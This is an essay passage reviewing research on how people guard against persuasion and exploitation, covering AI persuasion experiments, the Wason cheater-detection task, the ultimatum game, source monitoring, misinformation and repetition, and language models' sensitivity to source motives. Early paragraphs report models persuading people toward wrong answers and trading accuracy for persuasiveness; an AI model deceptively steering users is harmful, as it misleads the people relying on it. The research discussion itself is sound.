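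Maynard's main evidence is an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with nearly 77,000 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The experiment mainly compared models with one another, and compared ways of training and instructing them, though Maynard presents it as showing that AI changes minds more than human writing does. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less.

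These differences are hard to explain by fluency or apparent disinterest, which all the models had. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute them to how much information each model put into its case. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People's checking of content seems to have failed here, since they were persuaded by factual claims that they could not easily verify. Maynard's non-signals might still explain why people listened to the models at all, but this study's design cannot show that.

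A smaller experiment did include human persuaders. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, a 2023 model much weaker than current ones. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political views. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, it was not clearly more persuasive than a human.

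If fluency and apparent disinterest were enough to get past people's defences, GPT-4 should have had an advantage in both conditions. It did not, which counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, but not decisively. The human opponents argued for assigned positions, so they had no obvious stake either. A debate also puts people on guard, and Maynard expects the effect mainly when people think they are getting help.

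Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring protection. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz while persuaders tried to steer them toward either the right answer or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another older model, succeeded more often in both directions than human persuaders who were paid for success. People gained more with the model than with human persuaders when the persuasion was truthful, and lost more when it was deceptive. We would expect this if people yield more readily to a model, and there is no sign that they become better at telling its good advice from its bad.

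None of these experiments isolates the qualities Maynard has in mind. A direct test would give everyone the same answers from the same model, tell half of them that its owner earns a commission, and separately vary how polished the answers are. If he is right, people who hear about the commission should become more careful, and those who don't should trust a polished wrong answer more than a clumsy one. He also speculates that experienced users may be more vulnerable than beginners, because they use models more and are confident they would notice a problem. He admits that experience could equally make them more careful.

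Maynard thinks the problem may not be permanent, because much of human vigilance is learned. People became more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century as they got used to its methods. They could learn to discount a model's fluency too, if they find out when it has misled them. But people who rely on a model won't notice many of its mistakes.

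## Whether people have a special ability to spot cheats

People are bad at catching liars by watching them, but lying is only one way to take advantage of someone. A friend can also borrow a car and return it with an empty tank. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the human mind contains a procedure for detecting cheaters, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its condition. If they are right, people make one of the best-known errors in the psychology of reasoning because a defence against exploitation is being tested on problems that don't involve cheating.

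### The four-card problem

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the test in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. You can see an A, a B, a 2 and a 5. The rule is "If there is an A on one side of a card, then there is a 2 on the other side." Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

Only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 2 on the other would break the rule. So for each card, you have to ask whether its hidden side could complete that combination.

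| Visible side | Could this card break the rule? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, if the number is not 2 | Yes |
| B | No, because the rule covers only cards with an A | No |
| 2 | No, because any letter can go with a 2 | No |
| 5 | Yes, if the letter is an A | Yes |

Most people choose the A and the 2, or just the A. According to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013), only about 10% choose the A and the 5. Making the rule about something familiar doesn't reliably help. People also do badly with "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice", for example.

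People do far better when the rule is "If someone is drinking beer, then they must be over 18" and the cards show beer, Coke, 24 years and 16 years. Most see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. *Reason and less* (2014) reports that correct answers rise from about 6% to about 80%, although the two problems have the same structure. But everyone knows this law, and many people can remember someone who broke it, so familiarity might explain the difference.

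In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) ruled this out by inventing rules that no participant could have met before. One rule was that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root is an aphrodisiac, and a tribe's law reserves it for men with tattoos. In another, the rule only describes what people do, because tattooed men live in a different area and may eat whatever is available there. The cards show a man eating cassava root, a man eating molo nuts, a man with a tattoo and a man without one. In both stories, the right choices are the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo.

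Cosmides gave these problems to 24 Harvard undergraduates and gave another 24 a version in which one person offers the other a private deal. Each student also solved an abstract problem and one with a familiar kind of rule, about how people travel to different cities.

| Rule | Correct when the exchange was a law | Correct when the exchange was a private deal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar exchange | 75% | 71% |
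| Unfamiliar description | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar description | 46% | 38% |

Students did better on an exchange they had never heard of than on a description of something they knew well. Other researchers have since found similar results with various social rules, in children as well as adults. Researchers disagree about what causes these results.

### Looking for cheats instead of counterexamples

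Two people can both gain by exchanging things or favours, but someone who keeps helping people who give nothing back will lose each time. Cosmides therefore argues that exchange could evolve only among individuals who could detect cheats. They would need to check anyone who has taken a benefit and anyone who has given nothing in return, but they would not need to search for exceptions to every kind of rule.

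In the beer and cassava problems, these happen to be the same people one must check to get the logically correct answer. With letters and numbers there is no benefit to take and no requirement to meet, so the procedure does not apply. On this view, people who fail the abstract problem are using minds that evolved for a different task.

The evolutionary argument cannot by itself establish that people have a special ability to spot cheats. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) acknowledge that a creature with a powerful general intelligence could trade without any special procedure. Cosmides needed a problem in which looking for cheats and following logic would lead to different answers, and she found one by swapping the two halves of the rule: "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root."

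Under a literal reading of this rule, only a tattooed man who does not eat cassava root breaks it, so the logically correct choice is to check the tattooed man and the man eating nuts. But neither can be a cheat, because the first has the tattoo required to eat cassava root and the second isn't eating any. Someone looking for cheats would instead check the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo. 67% of students did this when the rule was a law, and 75% did when it was a private deal. Only one of the 48 students chose the logically correct cards.

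These students may not have been illogical. The story had told them that men needed a tattoo to eat the root, so they could sensibly have taken the rule to mean "only men with tattoos may eat cassava root", which would make their choices logically correct. The experiment shows that people respond to the arrangement behind a rule more than to the order of its words, but it is weaker evidence that they have a procedure specifically for spotting cheats.

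People's choices also depend on whose side they take. Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug gave people a rule that anyone who gets a pension must have worked for the firm for at least ten years. Almost everyone who took the employer's side checked the person with a pension and the person who had worked fewer than ten years. Those who took the employees' side were looking for an employer who had failed to pay, and they preferred, by six to one, to check the person who had worked for 12 years and the person without a pension.

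### Three rival explanations

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak think the ability extends to every rule about what people may do. They argue that people learn a general pattern from experience, called a permission schema, in which someone must meet a certain condition before taking a certain action. People who use this schema know to check anyone who has taken the action and anyone who has not met the condition. Cheng and Holyoak tested a rule with almost no content, "If one is to take action 'A', then one must first satisfy precondition 'P'", and 61% of people chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objects that the permission problem also restated its rule in other words, which may have helped people choose correctly.

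Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, think that people interpret the rule as they would any other remark, notice whichever consequences come to mind most easily, and choose the cards that bear on those. This explanation does not involve reasoning about permissions or cheats. If it is right, people should do well whenever a violation is easy to picture and worth knowing about. Dan Sperber is also the first author of *Epistemic Vigilance*, so he is not objecting to evolved defences in general.

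Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, illustrate this with a problem about a prince who boasts that, thanks to his economic policies, anyone of working age in his principality has a job. An exception would prove him wrong, and it is easy to picture because there is a common word for it, "unemployed". When asked to check the boast, 70% of participants chose the right cards. Only 25% did so when the prince said instead that anyone over 65 has no job.

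Nobody in this problem takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it, so people can solve the task without looking for a cheat. But in the version people did well on, a ruler has an obvious motive to exaggerate. Some participants may have succeeded because they distrusted him, which would be a form of vigilance toward the source.

*Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people checked whether a travel agency's clients had followed a rule that anyone going to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62% checked the client going to East Africa and the client without the vaccination. In another version, the rule had the same wording but had been dropped, and some clients did not know this. Only 15% then chose those two. Most instead checked the client going to East Africa and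 the client who had the vaccination, presumably because they now wanted to find clients who had followed the old rule unnecessarily.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that the easy and hard problems differ in logical form. A rule about letters and numbers states that one thing goes with another, and the task is to find out whether that is true. The beer rule places a requirement on anyone who drinks beer, and the task is to find out whether people have met it, not whether the rule is true. People doing this task naturally check those who may have broken the rule. In *Why we are so good at catching cheaters* (Fodor, 2000), he argues that the evidence for a special module depends on a questionable assumption about conditionals like the beer rule.

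### Experiments that try to separate them

Cheng and Holyoak's theory and Fodor's both predict that people will do well with any rule of conduct. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, tested this by removing the benefit from such rules. They invented a tribal law that people must tie a piece of red rock around one ankle before an activity, and varied the activity. They then did much the same with department store rules. They gave each rule to 25 people.

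| What the rule regulated | Chose the right cards |
|---|---|
| Going out at night | 80% |
| Staying home at night | 52% |
| Taking out the garbage | 44% |
| Approving sales over $30 | 72% |
| Signing blue inventory forms | 48% |
| Filing blue inventory forms | 32% |

Students like going out, and the store loses more when someone fails to pay for an expensive item. Nobody gains an obvious advantage by breaking the other four rules, and people did worse on all four. This counts against the idea that all permissions are equally easy. But 52% and 44% are still well above the usual 5–30% for descriptive rules, so a general understanding of permissions may explain part of the success. The groups were also small, and the difference between 72% and 48% is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any difference will be in the expected direction.

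The next experiment kept the rule the same and changed the people who might break it. In the scenario, Dover High is a good school because residents of Dover City pay high taxes for it, and only students who live in Dover City may attend. Participants supervised four volunteers who assigned students to schools. When the volunteers were mothers who handled their own children's documents and might have cheated, 68% of participants chose the right cards. The figure was 45% when the volunteers were angry with the supervisor and wanted to cause chaos, and 27% when they were absent-minded elderly women who might have made mistakes.

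In a larger version with about 350 people, 64% chose correctly when the volunteers intended to break the rule, would benefit from doing so and could do it easily. About 46% chose correctly when one of these conditions was missing, and about 26% when two or all three were missing. The school loses just as much money when an undeserving child gets in by mistake, but people were less likely to choose correctly in that case.

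Neither the permission schema nor Fodor's account of logical form can easily explain this, because the rule was identical throughout. Relevance theory offers a better explanation, since a violation may seem more worth knowing about when someone is cheating. Cosmides and colleagues argue that a violation should seem most relevant when safeguards are supposed to make cheating hard, because it would show that the safeguards had failed. Yet people did worse in that condition. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the researchers' opinion of what readers find relevant, which relevance theorists could dispute.

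The scoring may also exaggerate the effect, because an answer counted as correct only if a person chose the two right cards and no others. Someone supervising forgetful volunteers might sensibly check every document, but that answer would count as wrong.

However, people easily find accidental violations of safety rules, such as "if you are working with toxic gases, then you must wear a gas mask". Forgetting the mask is as dangerous as refusing to wear it. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this skill to another specialised procedure, for dealing with hazards. A critic could reply that their account seems to need a new procedure for each new kind of task people do well.

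*Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient with bilateral limbic system damage* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) describes R.M., a man who injured his brain in a bicycle accident at 25. The damage affected his orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and disconnected both amygdalae, which are involved in emotion. He solved 70% of reasoning problems about safety rules but only 39% of those about social exchanges. A comparison group of 37 people without brain damage averaged 71% and 70%, so the two kinds of problem were about equally hard for them. R.M.'s family said he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

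This suggests that reasoning about exchanges and reasoning about precautions depend on at least partly different processes. But the exchange score comes from one patient's answers to only 18 problems, and that patient, R.M., also had difficulty understanding what other people think and feel. *Theory of mind broad and narrow* (Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, 2006) reports that reasoning about exchanges engages brain areas used for understanding other minds, while reasoning about precautions does not. R.M. may therefore have lost a general ability to work out people's intentions, which is needed to detect cheats, rather than a separate ability to detect them.

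*Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar of Ecuadorian Amazonia* (Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides, 2002) tested whether the ability to spot cheats depends on living in a modern economy. The 21 Shiwiar participants lived by hunting, fishing and gardening. They could not read, so the researchers used photographs behind little doors. Between 81% and 86% chose each card that could reveal a cheat, compared with 75–92% of Harvard students on similar problems.

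But many Shiwiar also chose cards that could not reveal a cheat. With the standard rule, ten of the 21 checked the person who had already met the requirement, so at most 11 (52%) could have given the exact answer that counted as correct at Harvard. Sugiyama and colleagues suggest that people who have never taken a test are not used to ignoring interesting information, such as who has been generous. That is plausible, but the study is stronger evidence that the Shiwiar check possible cheats than that they check only possible cheats.

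In *When Falsification Strikes*, a reply to Fodor, Cosmides and Tooby (2008) say they have a policy of testing every coherent rival explanation. Sperber and Girotto think the card task cannot settle the matter, however many versions researchers try, because people's understanding of the problem guides their choices before any special procedure for spotting cheats can begin. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people find rule-breakers more easily when they have reason to suspect someone of taking an undeserved benefit on purpose. This ability would be useful whether it evolved for that purpose or people learned it.

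### Refusing an unfair share

Spotting exploitation protects people only if they act on it. Economists study one possible response with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money between herself and a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, but if he refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the proposer offers the responder 1 and keeps 9. A responder who cares only about money should accept, because 1 is more than 0. A proposer who expects this should offer as little as she can. In practice, many people refuse low offers, and many proposers offer close to half. Unlike people who infer phantom costs, the responder doesn't need to suspect a hidden catch, because he can see what both players would get. The proposer also hasn't cheated in Cosmides's sense, since she has broken no agreement.

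Refusing a low offer makes more sense if the responder will play again and others will know what he did. Suppose that proposers offer 1 to anyone who always accepts and 4 to anyone known to refuse anything less. A responder who refuses three offers of 1 to earn this reputation gives up 3. He then gets 3 more in each round, so he recovers the loss in one round and gains from then on.

The proposer doesn't have to be certain that he will refuse. Let q be the chance that he refuses an offer of 1, and suppose that he would certainly accept 4. The low offer earns her 9 × (1 − q) on average, and the higher one earns her 6. The higher offer is better for her when

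9 × (1 − q) < 6, or q > 1/3.

A responder with a bad temper may therefore do better than a calm one, as long as proposers know about the temper.

People also refuse unfair offers when the players are anonymous and meet only once, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 in such a game loses 1 and gains no reputation. If more than a third of all responders refuse low offers, those offers no longer pay off for proposers and all responders get better ones, but a responder who accepts every offer benefits just as much.

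People who refuse a low offer may be following a habit that works in ordinary life, where people meet again and gossip. The social heuristics hypothesis explains cooperation between anonymous strangers in the same way. On this account, refusing is a mistake in the laboratory but protects people elsewhere, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein say of avoiding unknown odds. Alternatively, people may care about fairness or the proposer's intentions as well as money. Refusing would then not be a mistake, because they would be giving up 1 to punish someone who treated them badly. A single refusal fits both explanations. If refusing is a habit, people should do it less as they get used to games in which nobody will know what they did, whereas people who want to punish unfairness for its own sake should keep refusing.

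People who are quick to refuse an obviously unfair offer may still be easy to exploit in other ways. According to *The role of social cognition in decision making*, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain, refuse unfair offers more often than other people. This region overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, and Stone and colleagues note that patients with orbitofrontal damage are often vulnerable to scams and bad business deals. The comparison is loose because it combines different studies.

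### When the cheat hides the violation

In the card task, the experimenter states the rule, says why someone might have broken it, and provides reliable evidence on the back of each card. The participant only has to decide which cards to turn over. The victim of a swindle has to find out what the terms are, notice that the swindler has taken something, and discover that he has not paid for it. A skilled swindler makes all of this harder by keeping the terms vague, delaying the date when payment is due, or forging the receipt.

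In the school experiments, people checked for violations less accurately when a violation would be an innocent mistake, when the person seemed to gain nothing, and when safeguards seemed to make cheating hard. This suggests that an accountant who steals small sums could make people less likely to check by seeming forgetful, saying that the money goes to someone else, and talking a lot about the firm's strict controls.

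Refusing unfair offers has a similar weakness. A responder who knows that the proposer has 10 to divide may refuse an offer of 2. If the proposer convinces him that she has only 4, the same offer looks like an equal split. Refusing therefore protects him only to the extent that he can check the total. Someone who wants a negotiation to fail can also provoke him into refusing a reasonable offer by making it look insulting.

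Much manipulation involves no broken agreement. A salesman who pushes a bad product for a commission may deliver exactly what the contract says. The buyer is harmed by trusting bad advice, and checking whether the salesman kept his side of the deal will not reveal that the advice was bad.

People seem to have some ability to judge strangers before dealing with them. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (2024) reports that people can predict how cooperative strangers will be from limited information about the person and the situation. But better-than-chance accuracy can still be poor, as research on lie detection shows, and ordinary strangers are probably easier to judge than someone who has practised seeming cooperative.

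Cosmides and colleagues argue that cheater detection evolved more to help people choose whom to deal with in future than to help them recover what they have lost. If so, it offers little protection against a swindler who needs to succeed only once, and victims must remember who cheated them for it to work against one who comes back.

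## Whether people keep track of who told them what

People who take advice need to remember who gave it, just as victims need to remember who cheated them. A listener may judge an adviser's competence and benevolence well, but this won't help her a month later if she remembers his tip about a company's shares and forgets that he was selling them. Some checks don't need this kind of memory, since anyone can see that being 22 clashes with being a doctor, whoever said it. But to discount a claim because of who made it, people have to remember or work out where it came from, which psychologists call source monitoring.

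### How people infer where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account. Memories are not labelled with their source, so people infer it from what the memories contain, such as sights and sounds, a time and place, or traces of their own thinking. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining them. Most of these judgements are quick, but people can also reason about a memory's source. For example, someone might decide that they imagined a conversation because they have never met the other person.

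Suppose you remember that a savings bond pays 8% a year. You also remember a voice, a kitchen table and a man turning the pages of a brochure, so you conclude that a salesman told you, and you discount the figure. Three months later, you remember only that you saw the figure in print. You read the financial pages most weekends, so you attribute it to the newspaper and believe it. You reasoned sensibly both times, but you had fewer details to go on the second time. The salesman could have made the error more likely by laying out his brochure like a newspaper.

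The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* describes errors as minor as telling a joke to the person who told it to you and as serious as mistaking a dream of childhood abuse for a real event. Language models have a related difficulty telling sources apart within a single prompt, where a user's request and a stranger's document form one run of text.

### Mixing up what one saw and what one heard

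In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a traffic accident in which a red Datsun stopped at a yield sign. They then asked some of the viewers a question that mentioned in passing the car stopping at a stop sign. Those viewers were later worse at recognising the sign they had seen. Hundreds of studies have since found this misinformation effect, in which misleading information after an event harms people's memory of it.

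*Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* (O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much false accounts from witnesses can reduce people's accuracy. In its second experiment, people watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery, followed by three videos of supposed witnesses who got some details wrong. They then chose between the true version of each detail and the false one, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. In the main comparison, of 180 people, they were right 58% of the time about details the witnesses had got wrong and 72% of the time about other details.

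O'Donnell and colleagues also varied how often people heard each false detail and how many witnesses they heard. People were right 61% of the time about details they had heard misdescribed once, and 54% of the time about those they had heard misdescribed three times. Hearing three witnesses instead of one made almost no difference (57% and 58%). Across 19 comparisons from 12 studies, repetition increased the effect of false details on memory by 0.38 standard deviations. Across eight comparisons from two papers, the number of witnesses changed it by −0.01.

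A careful listener would consider how many independent witnesses support a detail and ignore how often each one repeats it. Suppose that two versions of a detail seem equally likely, and that each witness is right 70% of the time. If one witness supports a version, the chance that it is true is 70%, however often she repeats herself. If three independent witnesses support it, the chance is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. Someone who responds to repetition and ignores the number of witnesses will trust one persistent person too much and give too little weight to agreement among three independent people.

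People can often separate what they saw from what they were told later if they have a reason to. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) pooled 25 papers in which researchers warned people about misinformation just before the memory test. The warnings reduced the effect to less than half its size. People had already taken in the false details by then, so the warnings must have changed how they searched their memories or what they chose to report. This means the original memory had often survived. In one of the earliest studies, the effect almost disappeared when the misleading account came from a lawyer for one of the drivers in the accident.

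Warnings hardly affected people's accuracy on details that nobody had misdescribed. This could mean that warnings made people more discerning, or that they made people doubt the later accounts altogether. Those accounts usually contained nothing useful about these details, so ignoring them would not have reduced accuracy. Outside the laboratory, someone who ignores everything a witness said will also lose the true parts.

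People still make some errors after a very strong warning. In a procedure that Stephen Lindsay introduced to this research, the experimenter tells people that the story they read does not contain the correct answer to any question on the test. Anyone who remembers reading a detail in the story should therefore leave it out, so people who report it have probably forgotten where it came from.

### Messages that outlast their source

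During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues measured soldiers' opinions after an army propaganda film. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. This delayed gain in persuasion is called the sleeper effect. Hovland's team suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source, then forgotten the source and remembered the content. In later experiments, people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, so the researchers proposed instead that the message comes to mind without its source.

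*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 datasets in which people received a message along with a reason to discount it, such as an unreliable author. The table gives the average change in agreement over time, in standard deviations.

| What people received | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message with a reason to discount it | +0.08 |
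| No message | +0.08 |

On average, then, opinions rose no more over time after a discounted message than they did with no message. But trusted messages lost some of their influence, so the gap between trusted and discounted messages narrowed. A sensible listener who forgot the source would show much the same pattern. In the earlier example, a buyer puts the chance that a product is good at 90% if a disinterested adviser recommends it and 53% if a paid one does. If the buyer forgets which adviser it was and thinks either equally likely, the chance is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.45), or 67%, so forgetting helps the paid adviser and hurts the disinterested one.

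Discounted messages did become more persuasive when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned only afterwards that they should discount it. In those cases, agreement rose by 0.25. When people learned this beforehand, there was no clear rise. Perhaps people who know about a bias from the start can doubt each argument as they read it, while those who find out at the end have already absorbed the arguments. If so, when a newspaper discloses that a columnist works for an oil company, the warning would wear off sooner if it came in the last line than if it came at the start. The figure of 0.25 is fairly uncertain because the typical study had only 27 people in the group that received a discounted message, and most participants were students.

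### Repetition

People tend to find repeated statements truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. True and false statements gained by similar amounts, so repetition makes people more willing to believe a statement without making them better at judging whether it is true. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), ratings kept rising with up to 27 repetitions. Prior opinions don't fully protect people. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found the effect in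 people who accept the science that the claims deny.

Repetition is usually thought to make a statement more believable because it makes the statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth without noticing what caused it. The effect depends a great deal on what happens when they first encounter the statement.

| At first exposure, people | Effect of repetition on later ratings |
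|---|---|
| Only read or listened | 0.47 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| Judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| Learned that its source was unreliable | −0.73 |

In the last case, people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones, so they were using what they knew about the source. That estimate comes from only 16 results, and the studies in each row differ in other ways too. By contrast, a general warning beforehand that some statements would be false made no clear difference (0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without). People given such a warning don't know which statements to doubt, whereas the eyewitnesses were warned about a particular account.

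### When familiarity is a good sign

Trusting familiar statements may be sensible outside these experiments, though it looks foolish in them because the researchers decide what to repeat. Many people can discover the same fact and pass it on, while mistakes tend to differ from one person to the next, so true statements may well come up more often than false ones. A valid argument is also easier to follow than a muddled one, so ease of understanding can be a sign of quality even without repetition.

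Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the statements you come across are true, and that you have heard 30% of the true ones before and 10% of the false ones. A manipulator then repeats false statements until you have heard 60% of them.

| | Chance that a familiar statement is true | Chance that a new statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody manipulates repetition | 92% | 76% |
| A manipulator repeats falsehoods | 67% | 88% |

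The manipulator turns familiarity from a reason to believe a statement into a reason to doubt it, even though most statements are still true. So an honest majority is not enough to make the habit of believing familiar statements sensible. If you had heard 30% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones before, 80% of both familiar and new statements would be true, and familiarity would not help you judge them.

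This helps to interpret Ye and colleagues' finding that repetition had about the same effect whatever share of the statements in an experiment was true. That share should affect how much people believe overall, not how much familiarity adds, so the finding need not mean that people fail to adapt. To adjust for familiarity, they would need to notice whether the repeated statements were true more often than the new ones. People seem able to learn this, since Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect reversed after people came to associate ease of processing with falsehood. But outside the laboratory, people seldom find out soon enough which of the things they heard were false.

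A manipulator with a large advertising budget can therefore exploit a sound habit without making a convincing argument. The listener's best defense is to remember that all ten times he heard the claim, it came from the same advertiser, and to count them as one.

### How far corrections work

*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis of 65 results, found that corrections reduced belief in falsehoods by about 0.75 standard deviations on average. The average reduction was about 1.1 standard deviations for falsehoods that researchers had invented, but only about 0.3 for real-world ones, which people may have heard many times before. All three figures are converted from correlations.

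Misinformation can also keep influencing people after it has been corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining influence of about 0.1. Corrections worked less well when the falsehood had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. They worked better when the source of the falsehood made them, which a manipulator is unlikely to do.

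A meta-analysis of scientific misinformation by Chan and Albarracín seemed to reach a much bleaker conclusion, that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful (0.11, not clearly different from zero). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this average combines two different quantities, how much of the misinformation's effect a correction removes and how much remains. Suppose people's belief in a claim rises from 20 to 60 when they read it and falls to 40 after a correction. The correction removed 20 points and left 20. Averaging these as +20 and −20 gives zero, even though the correction undid half of the increase.

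In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) separated the two using the same data and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48, while 0.39 of the falsehood's effect remained. He warns against relying even on these figures, because the studies differ so much. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their original average as a measure of whether a correction defeats a falsehood or only weakens it. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 and say they never suggested it was zero. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail, so the true figure may be lower. Both sides' figures support the view that correcting false scientific claims helps but usually leaves part of the false belief in place.

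Source monitoring may partly explain why falsehoods can still influence people after being corrected. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024) describes an account in which the falsehood and its correction both stay in memory. Someone who recalls only the falsehood may accept it because it feels familiar. But the influence does not always last. In *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), a false accusation strongly harmed people's impression of someone, but only one of three experiments found any harm remaining after a retraction, and it was small.

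### Remembering cheats

People don't seem to recognise cheats' faces any better than other people's, although they should be especially good at remembering cheats if they evolved to avoid them. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* (2012) found no such advantage and notes that several earlier studies found none either. But recognising someone's face doesn't tell you whether to deal with him again unless you also remember what he did.

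Memory for behaviour is hard to measure because people can guess. Let m be the chance that someone who recognises a cheat's face remembers the cheating, and g the chance that they guess "cheat" when they don't. Their chance of giving the right answer is

m + (1 − m) × g.

Suppose people remember the cheating of 20% of the cheats they recognise (m = 20%), whether the face looks shifty or honest. When they don't remember, they guess "cheat" for 70% of shifty faces and 30% of honest ones. They will then correctly identify 76% of the shifty-looking cheats they recognise and 44% of the honest-looking ones. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (2016) found that people who could not remember what someone had done showed a strong bias of this kind, guessing from the face.

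*Impaired memory for cooperative interaction partners in borderline personality disorder* (2020) reports how often people correctly classified others as cheats or cooperators. People with and without the disorder did about equally well, so the table combines their results.

| | Untrustworthy face | Trustworthy face |
|---|---|---|
| Had cheated | 41% | 26% |
| Had cooperated | 23% | 38% |

Cheats had an average advantage of only about three percentage points, compared with 15 points for people whose behaviour matched their looks. Since these scores include guesses, much of the 15-point advantage could come from people guessing based on faces. Expectations may also affect memory itself. *Trustworthy Tricksters* (2016) reports that among people with a strong fear of exploitation, memory for what someone did depended on whether it went against a bad first impression. A general ability to remember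 cheats would not produce these patterns. If a swindler looks honest, some of his victims are likely to forget what he did and then guess in his favour.

People do better with unreliable informants, at least when there are few to keep track of. In some of the studies behind Ye and colleagues' figure of −0.73, people could identify the false statements with a simple rule, such as that everything a female voice said was false. One such rule covers dozens of statements, but someone who meets dozens of strangers has to remember each stranger separately.

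### Whether remembering the source is enough

People could perhaps manage without remembering sources if they judged each claim when they heard it and remembered only the verdict. Repetition had only a small effect on people who had first judged whether a statement was true, which suggests that this helps. But people seem to lose track of their verdicts much as they lose track of sources. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit disappears after about two days. In the sleeper effect, people who at first discounted a message later came to agree with it more if they had learned about its source only after the message.

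Source monitoring is therefore better understood as a condition for other defences than as a defence itself. People need it to allow for a salesman's commission, avoid a known cheat or count independent witnesses. But someone who remembers every source and trusts them all is still easy to swindle, and even people who know the source may not use what they know. In experiments by Weaver and colleagues, which O'Donnell and colleagues describe, participants read opinions from members of a focus group, each with the speaker's name attached. When one member gave the same opinion three times, participants thought that more of the group shared it, although they could see that all three statements came from one person.

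## Whether language models allow for a source's motives

A person who hears a sales talk has to remember later that a salesman gave it, but the text a language model reads often includes its source, such as the sender's name or the website's address. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models that read conflicting claims from different sources consistently preferred the sources with better reputations. But a source with a good reputation can still have a reason to mislead, like a respected doctor whom a drug company pays for each prescription.

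### When the motive is stated

Researchers have tested whether language models allow for a source's motives by giving them tasks that psychologists designed for people. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with the online game that Watson and Morgan had used. Two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones there are in a series of pictures. One player sees easy pictures, and the other then sees harder pictures with the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees a number from the first and may revise the guess. Sometimes the number is advice, which may be dishonest. At other times it is the first player's actual answer, which the second player sees without the first player knowing. That answer deserves more weight than advice because the first player didn't choose it to influence anyone.

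GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played this game against a copy of themselves. As people do, both shifted their own answers further toward an answer they had spied on than toward advice. The shift was also larger when the players shared their winnings than when they competed.

When the researchers asked the models to reason in writing before revising, the models moved further toward both advice and spied answers. In three of the four cases they moved more than 60% of the way, whereas people moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward spied answers. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the models' first guesses were right only 16–43% of the time, compared with 55% for people, so the models had more to gain from a player with clearer pictures.

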